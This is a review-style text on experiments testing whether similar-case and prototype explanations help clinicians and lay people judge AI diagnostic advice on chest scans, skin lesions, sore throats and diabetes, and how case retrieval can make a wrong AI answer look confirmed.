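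Accuracy was 34.7% without the system and 42.2% with it. The difference could be chance (p = 0.083), and it is about half the size of the one Choe and colleagues found. The effect on speed was clearer. Reading time fell by 31.3% with the system, even though the radiologists consulted additional information more often (in 72% of readings, compared with 43% without it). Examples made people slower in the EEG study, and perhaps in the gestational-age study. In this study, the examples may have replaced a slower search, because a radiologist who is unsure about a rare lung disease will otherwise look for a textbook picture.

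This system didn't offer a single answer either, but its list of candidate diseases is a strong hint. The study measured the combined effect of the scans, the list and the reference material, so it can't show that seeing similar patients is what helped.

### The rise from 78.8% to 80.9%

In their review of explanations in medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues cite an accuracy gain from 78.8% to 80.9% as evidence for example-based explanations. They describe an experiment in which 16 readers saw similar cases in a "frictional" design, which deliberately makes the user do some of the thinking. The source is almost certainly *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), which fits this description.

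In that experiment, 16 orthopaedists looked for fractured vertebrae in X-rays. They first decided unaided, then saw similar past cases, some with a fracture and some without, and made a final decision. The AI did not recommend either answer, so the cases did not explain any AI advice, and the result can't show that adding examples improves on showing an AI's answer alone.

A gain of 2.1 points is about two more correct readings in every hundred. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues call the gain significant and say that specialists in particular benefited, which is too favourable a description for a result of this size. Cabitza and colleagues write in their own summary that the support did not notably improve accuracy, although the physicians became more confident and the less experienced ones especially found it useful.

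### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement between these studies arises because they made different comparisons. Choe and colleagues and Röhrich and colleagues compared retrieved scans with no assistance and found gains of 14.8 and 7.5 points. Xu and colleagues compared the AI's answer plus similar images with the AI's answer alone and found differences of +1.5 points for lay people and −4.8 for physicians, neither distinguishable from zero. Labelled cases carry some of the same information as an AI's answer, so cases that help on their own can add almost nothing once someone has that answer.

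The purpose of the search probably matters too. Doctors search an atlas to settle a question, whereas the program in the skin experiments chose images to match a diagnosis the AI had already made. Because every similar image had that diagnosis, participants could see what the disease looks like but not that another disease looks the same. The chest-scan program used by Choe and colleagues retrieved the nearest scans whatever their diagnosis, so if the three neighbours had three different diseases, the radiologist learned that the case was ambiguous. Nobody has compared the two kinds of search on the same patients, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

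The rarity of the disease might also matter. Most doctors know what eczema looks like and gain little from three more examples, but few have seen many patients with a rare lymphoma of the skin. The physicians' results by disease fit this idea. With similar images, they did 11.8 points worse on atopic dermatitis than with the answer alone, and 7.4 points better on cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. But each difference has a margin of error of nearly 20 points, and someone who looks through four diseases will usually find some pattern.

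The chest studies don't settle the question. Röhrich and colleagues covered 22 diseases, compared with four in the study by Choe and colleagues, and found a smaller gain. In Choe's study, accuracy improved most clearly for usual interstitial pneumonia, one of the more common of these diseases, rising from 52.4% to 72.8%. Archives also tend to hold few examples of rare diseases, so the search is most likely to fail on the rare cases doctors most need help with.

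Xu and colleagues favour expertise as the explanation, and it surely plays some part. Someone who can't tell an irregular border from a regular one can't reject a bad match. Tschandl and colleagues found that the least experienced clinicians gained the most from good AI support, and novices do have the most to gain from copying. But the contrast between deferential lay people and resilient physicians comes from two different tasks, one with two possible answers and the other with dozens. The readers in the chest studies included fully trained radiologists, and on average they still got fewer than half of the cases right unaided. When a task is that hard, similar cases can help even an expert because she doesn't know the answer, but for the same reason she may not notice when the cases are misleading.

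None of these experiments tried every combination on the same readers. Xu and colleagues had no condition with similar images alone, the chest studies had none with an AI diagnosis alone, and Tschandl and colleagues tested probabilities and similar images separately but not together. Chest scans would be a good place to test all the combinations, since the readers in those studies had room to improve and retrieved cases seemed to help them. If radiologists who have the AI's diagnosis read rare lung diseases better when they also see three similar scans, the scans add something the diagnosis doesn't. The study would need many cases in which the AI is wrong and the radiologist was right at first, because the skin experiment with physicians had so few.

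## Do case-based explanations work better than other kinds of explanation?

Screen space is limited, so developers who add similar cases often leave out another kind of explanation, such as a box or heat map on the image, a chart of the most important features, or the AI's confidence. In the skin-disease experiments, similar images and heat maps performed about equally well. In other studies that compared cases with another explanation of the same advice, the better explanation depended on the task. Physicians reading chest X-rays did better with boxes than with a prototypical image, while clinicians diagnosing sore throats did better with example images than with a feature chart. No experiment has clearly shown that either cases or the alternatives help clinicians reject wrong advice.

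### Boxes and prototypes on chest X-rays

The "simple trust" measure comes from an experiment that compared the two kinds of explanation directly. In 2022 the researchers recruited 220 physicians in the United States, including 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were early in their careers, with a median of three years in practice. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from "ChestAId", which the researchers presented as a deep-learning tool about as good as an expert.

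ChestAId was a simulation that showed advice radiologists had prepared beforehand. Each physician received correct advice on six randomly chosen X-rays and incorrect advice on the other two. Each piece of advice came with a random confidence figure between 65% and 94%. Some physicians saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The rest saw a second X-ray, a prototypical example of the diagnosis, with text saying that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it. Physicians first read a short clinical note and examined the X-ray in a full viewer. Then the advice appeared, and they could accept, modify or reject it.

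| | Box on the image | Prototypical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

When the AI's advice was right, physicians who saw boxes marking the abnormality were 7.5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw other patients' X-rays, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They did better on six of the eight X-rays, the same on one and slightly worse on one. Much of the gap came from two images, one showing a rib fracture (64% against 46%) and the other a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest (97% against 80%). On the other six, the gap was less than four points. A broken rib is small on a chest X-ray, and a box shows where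 it is, while another patient's X-ray shows what to look for but leaves the physician to find it. This may explain much of the result, though the researchers did not test it.

Physicians with boxes diagnosed 76% of the X-rays correctly across both right and wrong advice, and those with prototypes diagnosed 71%. Accepting every ChestAId suggestion would have given them a score of 75%, so physicians did about as well as the tool with boxes and slightly worse with prototypes.

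### How little the wrong-advice results settle

With wrong advice, the prototype group did slightly better, and it's tempting to conclude that prototypes offer some protection. The difference is 2.5 points. If every answer counts as independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.261\times0.739}{238}+\frac{0.236\times0.764}{191}}\approx 0.042$$

A rough 95% interval for the difference, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from −6 to +11 points. Prototypes might therefore prevent up to one wrong diagnosis per nine answers, or cause up to one extra per 17. Even this interval is too narrow, because most physicians contributed two of these answers and all the answers concern the same eight images. The results for individual X-rays are no clearer, with prototypes doing better on four and boxes on the other four.

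An experiment would need about 4,700 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 points. If each physician made two such decisions, that would take about 2,400 physicians per group. The researchers acknowledge that this part of their study may have been too small. It does not prove that the type of explanation makes no difference when the AI errs.

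Whether ChestAId's advice was right clearly affected physicians' accuracy, and far more than the type of explanation did. Accuracy across both displays was 89% with right advice and 25% with wrong advice. The X-rays that came with wrong advice were chosen at random for each physician, so the comparison between right and wrong advice uses the same eight images. Because no group worked unaided, we can't tell how much of the 64-point gap came from right advice helping physicians and how much from wrong advice misleading them.

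### Is slower agreement a cost or a safeguard?

Physicians spent about four seconds longer on advice that came with a prototype, which is consistent with their lower simple trust. The researchers worry that agreeing quickly with advice explained by boxes could lead a physician to accept a wrong diagnosis. If they are right, the slower pace with prototypes might help prevent such errors.

Prototypes added 3.7 seconds when the advice was right and 4.0 when it was wrong, and physicians in neither group slowed down noticeably for wrong advice. Physicians shown prototypes probably needed the extra time to look at the second X-ray. If they had been checking more carefully, one would expect most of the extra time to go to the doubtful cases. Because the two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was wrong, the gap in simple trust in those cases probably reflects speed more than willingness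 to agree.

Among 100 patients, with a tool that is right 75% of the time, the boxes would give about 5.6 more correct diagnoses than the prototypes where the advice is right, and the prototypes would give about 0.6 more where it is wrong. To prefer prototypes on these figures, a hospital would have to regard a mistake caused by wrong advice as nine times as bad as a failure to benefit from right advice. If the prototypes' true protection against wrong advice were 11 points, the top of the interval, the mistake would need to be only about twice as bad. Some hospitals might well accept that ratio, for instance if the wrong advice was "normal" and the patient had a collapsed lung, but they would be relying on the most favourable number the data allow. For now, the slower agreement with prototypes looks like a drawback, though it could still turn out to be a safeguard against wrong advice.

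### Expertise, confidence and ratings

The benefit of boxes over prototypes depended on the doctor's specialty and ChestAId's stated confidence. When the advice was correct, doctors in internal and emergency medicine did significantly better with boxes only if confidence was 80% or more. Their odds of a correct diagnosis were then about five times as high as with prototypes. Radiologists did significantly better with boxes only if confidence was below 80%, with odds about three times as high. The researchers suggest that non-specialists were especially swayed by boxes shown with high confidence, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of prototypes shown with low confidence.

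The explanations changed along with the confidence figure. To make the simulation realistic, the researchers drew tighter boxes and chose more classic prototypes when confidence was high, and looser boxes and subtler prototypes when it was low. A radiologist who rejected correct advice at 70% confidence may have been reacting to the number or to an example that looked less like the diagnosis. The interaction was also only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.04), so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs different screens for different specialties.

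The physicians don't seem to have noticed any of this. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis. They did rate right advice as more useful than wrong advice, by 1.2 points among radiologists and only 0.4 among the other doctors, on a scale from −4 to 4. A questionnaire alone would have shown some of the difference between good and bad advice, but not the 7.5-point difference in accuracy between displays.

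### What the X-ray comparison leaves out

Three radiologists made the boxes and picked the prototypical X-rays by hand. A real network's heat map may spread over half a lung or highlight the wrong area, and its prototypes may be poor matches, as clinicians in the gestational-age study complained. The experiment therefore compares what the two kinds of explanation could achieve if the software worked well. Physicians also did not see the several similar cases that a retrieval system would offer, or any example of a different disease that looks similar.

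The larger gap is that no group saw the advice without an explanation. Boxes did better than prototypes, but that could be because the boxes helped, the prototypes hindered, or both. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023), summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, partly answers this for boxes. In it, 223 physicians saw chest X-rays with or without annotations as explanations. The annotations made internal and emergency doctors more accurate (p = 0.042) but had no clear benefit for radiologists (p = 0.12). If boxes add only a little to the advice, and prototypes do clearly worse than boxes, then prototypes may add nothing. But this inference combines two experiments with different physicians, and it can't replace a direct comparison with a group that saw only the advice.

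### Example images for sore throats

Examples had an advantage over other kinds of explanation in a study of remote diagnosis. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients had strep throat, a bacterial infection, from a description and a smartphone photograph. Each participant first judged four patients using the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms, and then four more using an AI's answer ("positive" or "negative") and one of three kinds of supporting information.

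One group saw figures for the AI's general performance, such as how often it detects strep. A second saw a bar chart of how much redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue contributed to the prediction. A third saw four photographs of other throats, two similar ones with the AI's diagnosis and two with the opposite diagnosis.

| | Performance figures | Feature chart | Example images |
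|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 39 | 39 | 43 |
| Strep cases recognised | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Cases without strep recognised | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Agreement with the AI | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Healthy-of-strep patients sent for a test | 45% | 51% | 40% |
| Trust in the tool (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Understanding of the tool (1 to 7) | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

Clinicians shown examples agreed with the AI significantly more often than those shown the feature chart, and the difference came entirely from patients without strep. The group shown performance figures was the closest to an answer-only condition, since those figures explain nothing about the individual patient. Clinicians shown examples also agreed with the AI more often than this group, but the difference was not significant.

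The AI in this experiment was always right. Gomez and colleagues chose this because each participant saw so few patients, and they list it among the study's limitations. Agreeing with the AI was therefore the same as being accurate, so a display that made clinicians accept any answer would have scored best. The examples don't seem to have simply pushed clinicians to agree, because they didn't raise acceptance of the AI's positive answers. Perhaps seeing two photographs of infected throats made a merely sore one look healthier by comparison. If so, they would probably also make an infected throat look healthier when the AI had missed the infection, but the experiment included no such case. Only two patients didn't have strep, so the result could also depend on their particular photographs.

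The study's main finding, that AI support beat the Centor score, also needs careful interpretation. Clinicians using the score recognised only 10% of strep cases. But the score put the probability of strep at 11% to 17% even for patients who had it, so a clinician who had to choose between "positive" and "negative" would sensibly choose "negative". Much of the improvement may come from the AI giving a plain answer.

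### A similar patient or a list of features

A smaller experiment in Ireland found no difference between explaining a model's prediction with a similar patient and explaining it with a feature chart. The researchers analysed answers from 19 obstetricians, four dietitians and two midwives, who estimated four women's risk of gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy. The clinicians first estimated each woman's risk from her family history, age, weight, white cell count and stage of pregnancy. They then saw a model's prediction of "high risk" or "low risk" with an explanation, and estimated again. For two of the women, the explanation was a bar chart showing how each fact had raised or lowered the risk. For the other two, it was the most similar woman in the training data whose outcome matched the prediction. In each pair, the model was right about one woman and wrong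 about the other.

The practitioners moved towards the model's verdict by about the same amount whether they saw the feature chart or the similar patient (p = 0.775). They ignored the verdict completely in 22% of cases with the chart and 18% with the similar patient, a difference of two decisions. They did not follow right verdicts significantly more than wrong ones. With similar patients, they moved further towards the wrong verdicts than the right ones, but each comparison rests on only 25 decisions and this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.206).

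The researchers warn that both explanations may lead to over-reliance. The result fits that warning, but the practitioners may have had no way to spot the model's errors. In this task the model was wrong if a woman it called low-risk went on to develop diabetes, and perhaps no one could have foreseen that from five facts. The practitioners' own first estimates for the same woman ranged from 5% to 80%. If the available facts couldn't reveal an error, no explanation could be expected to reveal it either. By contrast, a radiologist who accepts a false report of pneumonia could have seen on the X-ray that it was false.

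The measure of reliance was also crude. The researchers calculated the weight of advice by treating "high risk" as an estimate of 100% and "low risk" as 0%. An obstetrician who raises her estimate from 40% to 60% after a "high risk" verdict may have fully accepted the advice, but she scores only 0.33. This would blur any real difference between the two displays. As in the X-ray experiment, nobody saw the verdict without an explanation, so the study shows that practitioners respond to an explained verdict, but not whether the explanation contributed to their response.

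Participants' preferences were clearer. Twelve of the 25 wanted both explanations, ten wanted only the feature chart, two wanted neither, and one wanted only the similar patient. One obstetrician objected that a single similar patient doesn't predict the risk to her own patient, and asked for a large group of similar patients instead. Her objection is statistically sound, because one similar woman developing diabetes is very little evidence, whereas 30 out of 100 would give a risk estimate. Those who preferred the feature chart did not follow the model any more closely when they had it.

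### Cancer prescriptions

In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023) had 41 physicians and pharmacists, all frequent users of decision-support software, check chemotherapy prescriptions with an AI that recommended confirming or rejecting each one. Lu, in *Clinical decision support*, describes the tool as a mock-up modelled on the screens such practitioners normally use. Some recommendations came with no explanation, a condition that the X-ray and diabetes studies lacked, and others came with one of four kinds of explanation. Some of the recommendations were wrong.

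One kind of explanation was a similar earlier case. A "local" explanation gave the reasons for the recommendation on this patient, and a "global" one described how the AI decides in general. A "counterfactual" explanation stated what would have to be different for the recommendation to change. (Other researchers use these labels differently. The X-ray team called its prototypes "global" and the Irish team called its similar patients "local", so a headline that clinicians prefer local explanations may not tell a reader anything about cases.)

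According to a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, participants found the examples and the counterfactuals easier to understand than the other two kinds of explanation, but the kind of explanation did not affect how competent they considered the AI. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. The review does not break this result down by type, so it can't show whether examples were more or less misleading than the other kinds.

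Interviews suggest one reason. In an earlier study of 24 physicians and pharmacists by the same group, some skipped the explanations because they found them redundant or too slow to read, and others consulted them mainly to confirm what they already thought. In the 2023 study, several participants said the effort of working through the explanations would discourage them from using the tool. *Clinicians’ Voice* (2024), a review of such interviews, reports that practitioners also wanted general information about the AI. Pathologists in another study it cites wanted to know how conservative or liberal the system's decisions were and what data it had learned from, which they could not learn from similar cases.

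### Comparisons from 2026

Surgeons had little use for similar cases in a survey published in October 2026. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons a still image from an operation on the pituitary gland, which lies close to vital nerves and arteries. An AI's outlines of the anatomy appeared on the image with one of five additions:

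| Addition to the AI's outlines | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Map of the AI's certainty across the image | 4.18 |
| Certainty figure for each structure | 4.08 |
| Figure for how closely the scene matched the training images | 3.80 |
| The two most similar training images | 3.68 |
| Heat map | 3.62 |

When the surgeons ranked all five together with the plain outlines, the similar images came last, though not significantly below no explanation. Heat maps didn't rank significantly above the plain outlines either. The surgeons complained of too much information for a live operation, and one wrote that "even minor variations with high scene similarity will have significant surgical relevance". They thought the images would be more useful for teaching beginners.

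These results show only which displays the surgeons preferred. The displays were illustrations with invented numbers, all on the same picture, and nobody used them to make a decision. An operation is also one of the worst settings for a display that takes time to compare, so the ranking may not apply to a radiologist at a desk. Still, the surgeons preferred to see the AI's certainty, and a confidence figure is an alternative to a similar case that is much simpler to provide.

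Several other comparisons from 2026 do not include past cases. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compares feature attributions, counterfactuals and rules, and reports that clinicians valued all three. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* covers formats such as highlighted text, decision trees and flowcharts in a conversational AI for lung disease. Among its 22 clinicians, the format was linked to trust, mental effort and time, but had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, and a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. It recruited 101 radiologists, many more participants than most studies of similar-case explanations have had. A fourth arm with retrieved cases would have fitted its design well.

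### The case for examples in the review literature

Ud Din and colleagues give the most favourable verdict on case-based explanations, concluding in their review that example-based methods had the most consistently positive results in medical imaging. However, their category also includes counterfactual images, which are altered versions of the patient's own scan that would have led the AI to a different answer. The strongest study in the category, with 118 participants, compared these counterfactuals with two kinds of heat map. Understanding, trust and satisfaction were higher with the counterfactuals, but the participants were not experts and none of the displays showed a past case.

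The review's evidence on prototypes is less encouraging. In one study, six clinicians used a system that displayed prototypes with scores for medical attributes. The explanations improved the clinicians' accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, but raised their confidence in both cases. This pattern is familiar, though six people are too few to establish much.

Ud Din and colleagues make a stronger case against heat maps. In one experiment they describe, seeing the AI's answer raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map brought it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant. In another, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer did worse with more detailed explanations than with the simplest display. Heat maps have so far added little beyond the AI's answer, so even if cases beat them, that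 alone would be a weak reason to show cases. Ud Din and colleagues caution that the studies differ too much to rank the explanations firmly, and that direct comparisons on the same clinical task are rare.

### What recurs across tasks

The results don't support a general ranking. Boxes worked better than a prototype on chest X-rays, example images worked better than a feature chart on sore throats, and the differences on skin disease and gestational diabetes were too small to detect. The other explanations provided different kinds of information. A box on an X-ray shows where the fracture is, while a bar chart shows that redness counted for a lot in a throat the clinician can already see is red. The cases varied as much, from a single textbook image in one experiment to four photographs, some with the condition and some without, in another. A sensible guess is that an explanation helps when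 it supplies something the clinician lacks, such as the location of a small abnormality or a reminder of what a healthy throat looks like. The choice between cases and other explanations would then depend on the task, but nobody has yet tested this by varying the task and the display together.

Explanations failed more consistently when the advice was wrong. Physicians got only about a quarter of the X-rays right when ChestAId was wrong, whichever display they had. The diabetes practitioners followed wrong verdicts about as much as right ones, and explanations didn't help the cancer prescribers identify bad recommendations. In an experiment on diabetes self-management with participants who weren't clinicians, both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow wrong advice. These studies are too small or too indirect to show that cases are worse than other explanations when the advice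 is wrong, but they give no sign that cases are better.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations also repeatedly fail to match their behaviour. The X-ray display changed diagnoses without changing ratings, and the diabetes practitioners' preference for feature charts didn't affect how far they followed the model. In the strep study, two of the three AI groups trusted the AI less than the Centor score but agreed with the AI much more often. Opinions of a display can also differ from one question to another. Prescribers found examples easy to understand, but only one of the 25 diabetes practitioners wanted an example alone, and the neurosurgeons ranked similar images last. Clinicians can quickly understand what a similar case is meant to show and still doubt that one resemblance is a good reason to believe the diagnosis.

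## Why can examples persuade people that a wrong answer is right?

A case-based explanation can make a wrong answer look right even when everything in it is true. Many systems choose the examples after the model has made a diagnosis, and only from patients who had that diagnosis. If the model is wrong, the examples are still real patients with correct labels, and some will resemble the clinician's own patient. The clinician may take this resemblance as confirmation, although the system could also have found similar patients with several other diagnoses.

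Researchers have proposed other causes, such as confirmation bias and a tendency to forget how common each disease is. The evidence for them is uneven, and most of it comes from studies of lay people. Examples also don't always mislead. In two experiments, people rejected more wrong answers with examples than with another kind of explanation.

### How a wrong answer gets real cases to support it

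Suppose a patient has a harmless mole with an uneven edge, and an AI calls it a melanoma. The program then looks for similar photographs to display. These are the ten closest matches in an imaginary archive, with similarity measured from 0 to 1:

| Rank | Similarity | Diagnosis in the archive | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | Mole | No |
| 2 | 0.93 | Mole | No |
| 3 | 0.92 | Mole | No |
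| 4 | 0.91 | Melanoma | Yes |
| 5 | 0.90 | Mole | No |
| 6 | 0.89 | Mole | No |
| 7 | 0.88 | Melanoma | Yes |
| 8 | 0.87 | Mole | No |
| 9 | 0.86 | Mole | No |
| 10 | 0.85 | Melanoma | Yes |

Seven of the ten are moles, including the three closest. The program skips the moles because their diagnosis differs from the AI's, and displays numbers 4, 7 and 10. The doctor sees three confirmed melanomas, all of which look like her patient's lesion. If the program had displayed the three closest matches regardless of diagnosis, she would have seen only moles.

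The labels on the three photographs tell her nothing new. Whenever this AI answers "melanoma", the screen displays three melanomas, whatever the lesion really is. To work out how much they should change her mind, she can compare how likely the display is in each case:

$$\frac{P(\text{three melanomas displayed}\mid\text{AI says melanoma, lesion is a melanoma})}{P(\text{three melanomas displayed}\mid\text{AI says melanoma, lesion is a mole})}=\frac{1}{1}=1$$

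A ratio of 1 means that the labels should not change her estimate once she has seen the AI's answer. Only the closeness of the matches could give her more information. Matches should be closer on average when the AI is right, but a large archive weakens this clue. Xu and colleagues, whose skin-disease experiments used this kind of display, assembled a collection with 8,686 photographs of melanomas. The three closest matches from a collection that size will look somewhat like almost any dark, irregular spot. The doctor also can't judge a match score of 0.91 without knowing that the closest mole scored 0.94.

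The search may also repeat the model's mistake when it relies on the network's own description of each photograph, as it did in those experiments. If the network misclassified a mole as a melanoma because of its uneven edge, the search will probably rank melanomas with uneven edges first. The ten closest matches might then include none of the moles that a dermatologist would think of, even if the search ignored the diagnosis.

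Real lesions can cause this kind of confusion. In one of the errors Xu and colleagues show, their network called a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole with irregular features, a melanoma. The answer came with a written explanation that one half of the lesion didn't match the other. Pictures of three melanomas with the same irregularity would give a clinician the same reason to accept the wrong diagnosis.

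So far, though, the measured harm is small. In the lay experiment on skin disease, people were persuaded mostly by the AI's answer, and adding similar images made little measurable difference to how often they accepted wrong advice.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence that fits an answer one already has in mind. An AI that gives its answer first supplies such an answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) looked for this bias in 19 small studies with a total of 950 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most participants had only heard of machine learning or knew the basics.

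In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with an explanation of the model's prediction, and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The researchers removed the species names so that participants couldn't rely on their knowledge of birds. They tested four explanation methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use prototypes. ProtoTree reaches its answer by checking for one prototype after another, as in a game of twenty questions.

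| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heat map) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet (heat map) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree (prototypes) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

Kim and colleagues found that participants believed, on average, 60% of the wrong predictions. They conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong answers, and attribute this to confirmation bias.

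The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because no group judged the predictions without an explanation. With the species names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging them. Participants may have believed the wrong predictions because the explanations convinced them, or because they assumed that a computer is usually right.

The study is also weaker evidence against prototypes than its summary suggests. For ProtoPNet, the 53.6% is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Participants believed fewer wrong predictions with ProtoPNet than with GradCAM, though the difference is barely significant before correcting for multiple comparisons. ProtoTree did much worse, so the result seems to depend more on the particular system than on whether it uses prototypes.

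In a second task, participants saw four explanations of the same photograph, each supporting a different species, and had to pick the right one. On photographs that the networks had classified correctly, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. So prototypes for the right answer look somewhat better than prototypes for wrong ones, at least with ProtoPNet. A clinician who sees examples for only one diagnosis can't make this comparison.

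*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE's design is flawed for part-prototype networks because it hides the similarity scores, separates prototypes by class even though the networks often weigh them together, and asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. The objection about scores is good, since a low score might have warned participants that a match was weak. But the skin-disease display also drew its examples from a single class, so in that respect HIVE's design is close to what clinicians may see.

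Participants still wanted explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with them. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. People who acted on the second figure would accept up to about 11 extra errors per 100 decisions in exchange for explanations that hadn't reliably helped them spot errors.

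### Resemblance in the wrong features

Two cases can look alike and still differ in the one feature that decides the diagnosis. Someone who judges by overall appearance will then accept the match for the wrong reason.

Kim and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked participants to rate how closely each prototype resembled the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, these ratings were almost uncorrelated with the model's own similarity scores (0.06). The researchers also report a gap between the two for ProtoPNet, but from less data. Judging by their figures, they compared only ten ranks, and a correlation of −0.52 in one task may even mean moderate agreement, if rank 1 was the model's best match.

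van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested examples on a task with exact rules. They asked 45 healthy Dutch adults to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and to choose insulin doses with a computer's advice. One group got the advice alone, another got an "if... then" rule with it, and a third got two past situations. On a day of 8 degrees, for instance, the system might advise a lower dose and point out that the same advice had proved correct the day before, at 7 degrees, while a normal dose had been correct on a day of 31 degrees.

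Participants practised on 18 situations with feedback, then judged 30 more. The advice was right two-thirds of the time. Participants who saw examples followed it significantly more often than those who saw no explanation (p < 0.001), and so did those who saw rules (p = 0.049). The difference between examples and rules was not significant. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy.

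Van der Waa and colleagues say the explanations persuaded people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. This is probably true, but they inferred it from accuracy. The paper counts how often people followed the advice without separating right advice from wrong. If the only change had been that participants followed right advice more often, their accuracy should have risen as much as their agreement did. The rise in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance, although 45 people are too few to rule out a real one.

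In a separate experiment with 45 other people, participants who saw rules became better at naming the factor that determined the advice, while those who saw examples did no better than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.796). If the same holds for the people who chose doses, the examples led them to follow the advice without teaching them what it depended on.

The system's errors came from misplaced cut-offs, which examples are bad at revealing. The correct rule called for a higher dose above 26 degrees, but the system raised the dose only above 31. On a 28-degree day, a past day of 25 degrees, when nobody needed a higher dose, would look like an excellent match. But the correct cut-off lies between the two temperatures, and the example doesn't show it. Similarly, a mole and a melanoma can look alike even though only one is cancer.

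These examples persuaded people even though one of the two always had a different outcome, so an explanation can show the alternative and still persuade people. Because the program took the second example from the other side of the system's own cut-off, that example illustrated the reasoning behind the advice, whether or not the reasoning was right.

### Vivid cases and common diseases

A particular patient is easier to picture and remember than a percentage, so one case may sway a clinician more than it should. The only evidence on this comes from passing remarks in two think-aloud studies, in which people talked through their decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), a participant took four similar photographs of food as a sign that the AI "had data backing it up".

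Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023; not the ProtoPNet team) heard something similar from participants in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. One participant trusted the true outcomes of two similar people more than the AI's prediction. Copying those outcomes would have given about 60% accuracy, while the AI's accuracy on ordinary cases was 75% to 81%. Others were influenced by an example they remembered from the practice round. Neither study compared a vivid case with the same information presented less vividly, so vividness is a plausible cause but untested here.

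The idea that people forget how common each disease is has a firmer basis in psychology. In a classic experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short descriptions of men and asked whether each was an engineer or a lawyer. People judged by how well the description fitted each profession and largely ignored how many engineers and lawyers were in the group.

The same mistake could produce a large error with skin lesions. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 lesions that patients photograph are melanomas and the rest are moles. Suppose also that 8 of the melanomas and 99 of the moles closely resemble the melanomas in an archive. Then only 8 of the 107 lookalikes, or about 7%, are melanomas. A doctor who judges by resemblance alone would think the risk was much higher, and a screen that shows three melanomas and no moles leaves out the 99 moles that look similar. The AI's answer may justify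 a higher estimate, but the pictures mostly repeat evidence that the AI has already used.

It is unknown whether similar cases make people neglect these numbers more than they otherwise would. Xu and colleagues' experiment couldn't show this, because half of the photographs in their study of laypeople were melanomas. Even their whole collection had only about three moles for every melanoma, far fewer than a doctor sees.

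### When examples expose a wrong answer

If a person notices that the closest melanomas in the archive look nothing like the patient's mole, they have good reason to doubt the AI. Buçinca and colleagues found the best evidence for this argument in an online experiment with 102 Mechanical Turk workers.

Participants looked at 24 plates of food and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Some worked alone, some saw only a simulated AI's answer, and 65 saw the answer with an explanation. For half of the plates, the explanation was four photographs of similar plates that all shared the AI's answer. For the other half, it listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was right 75% of the time.

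| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

When the AI was wrong, participants did 15 points better if they saw similar plates than if they saw ingredient lists (p = 0.01). Yet they trusted the AI more and found it more helpful when it showed the lists. Anyone relying only on a questionnaire would have rated the lists as better, even though participants accepted more of the AI's errors with them. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost the same design and got the same main results.

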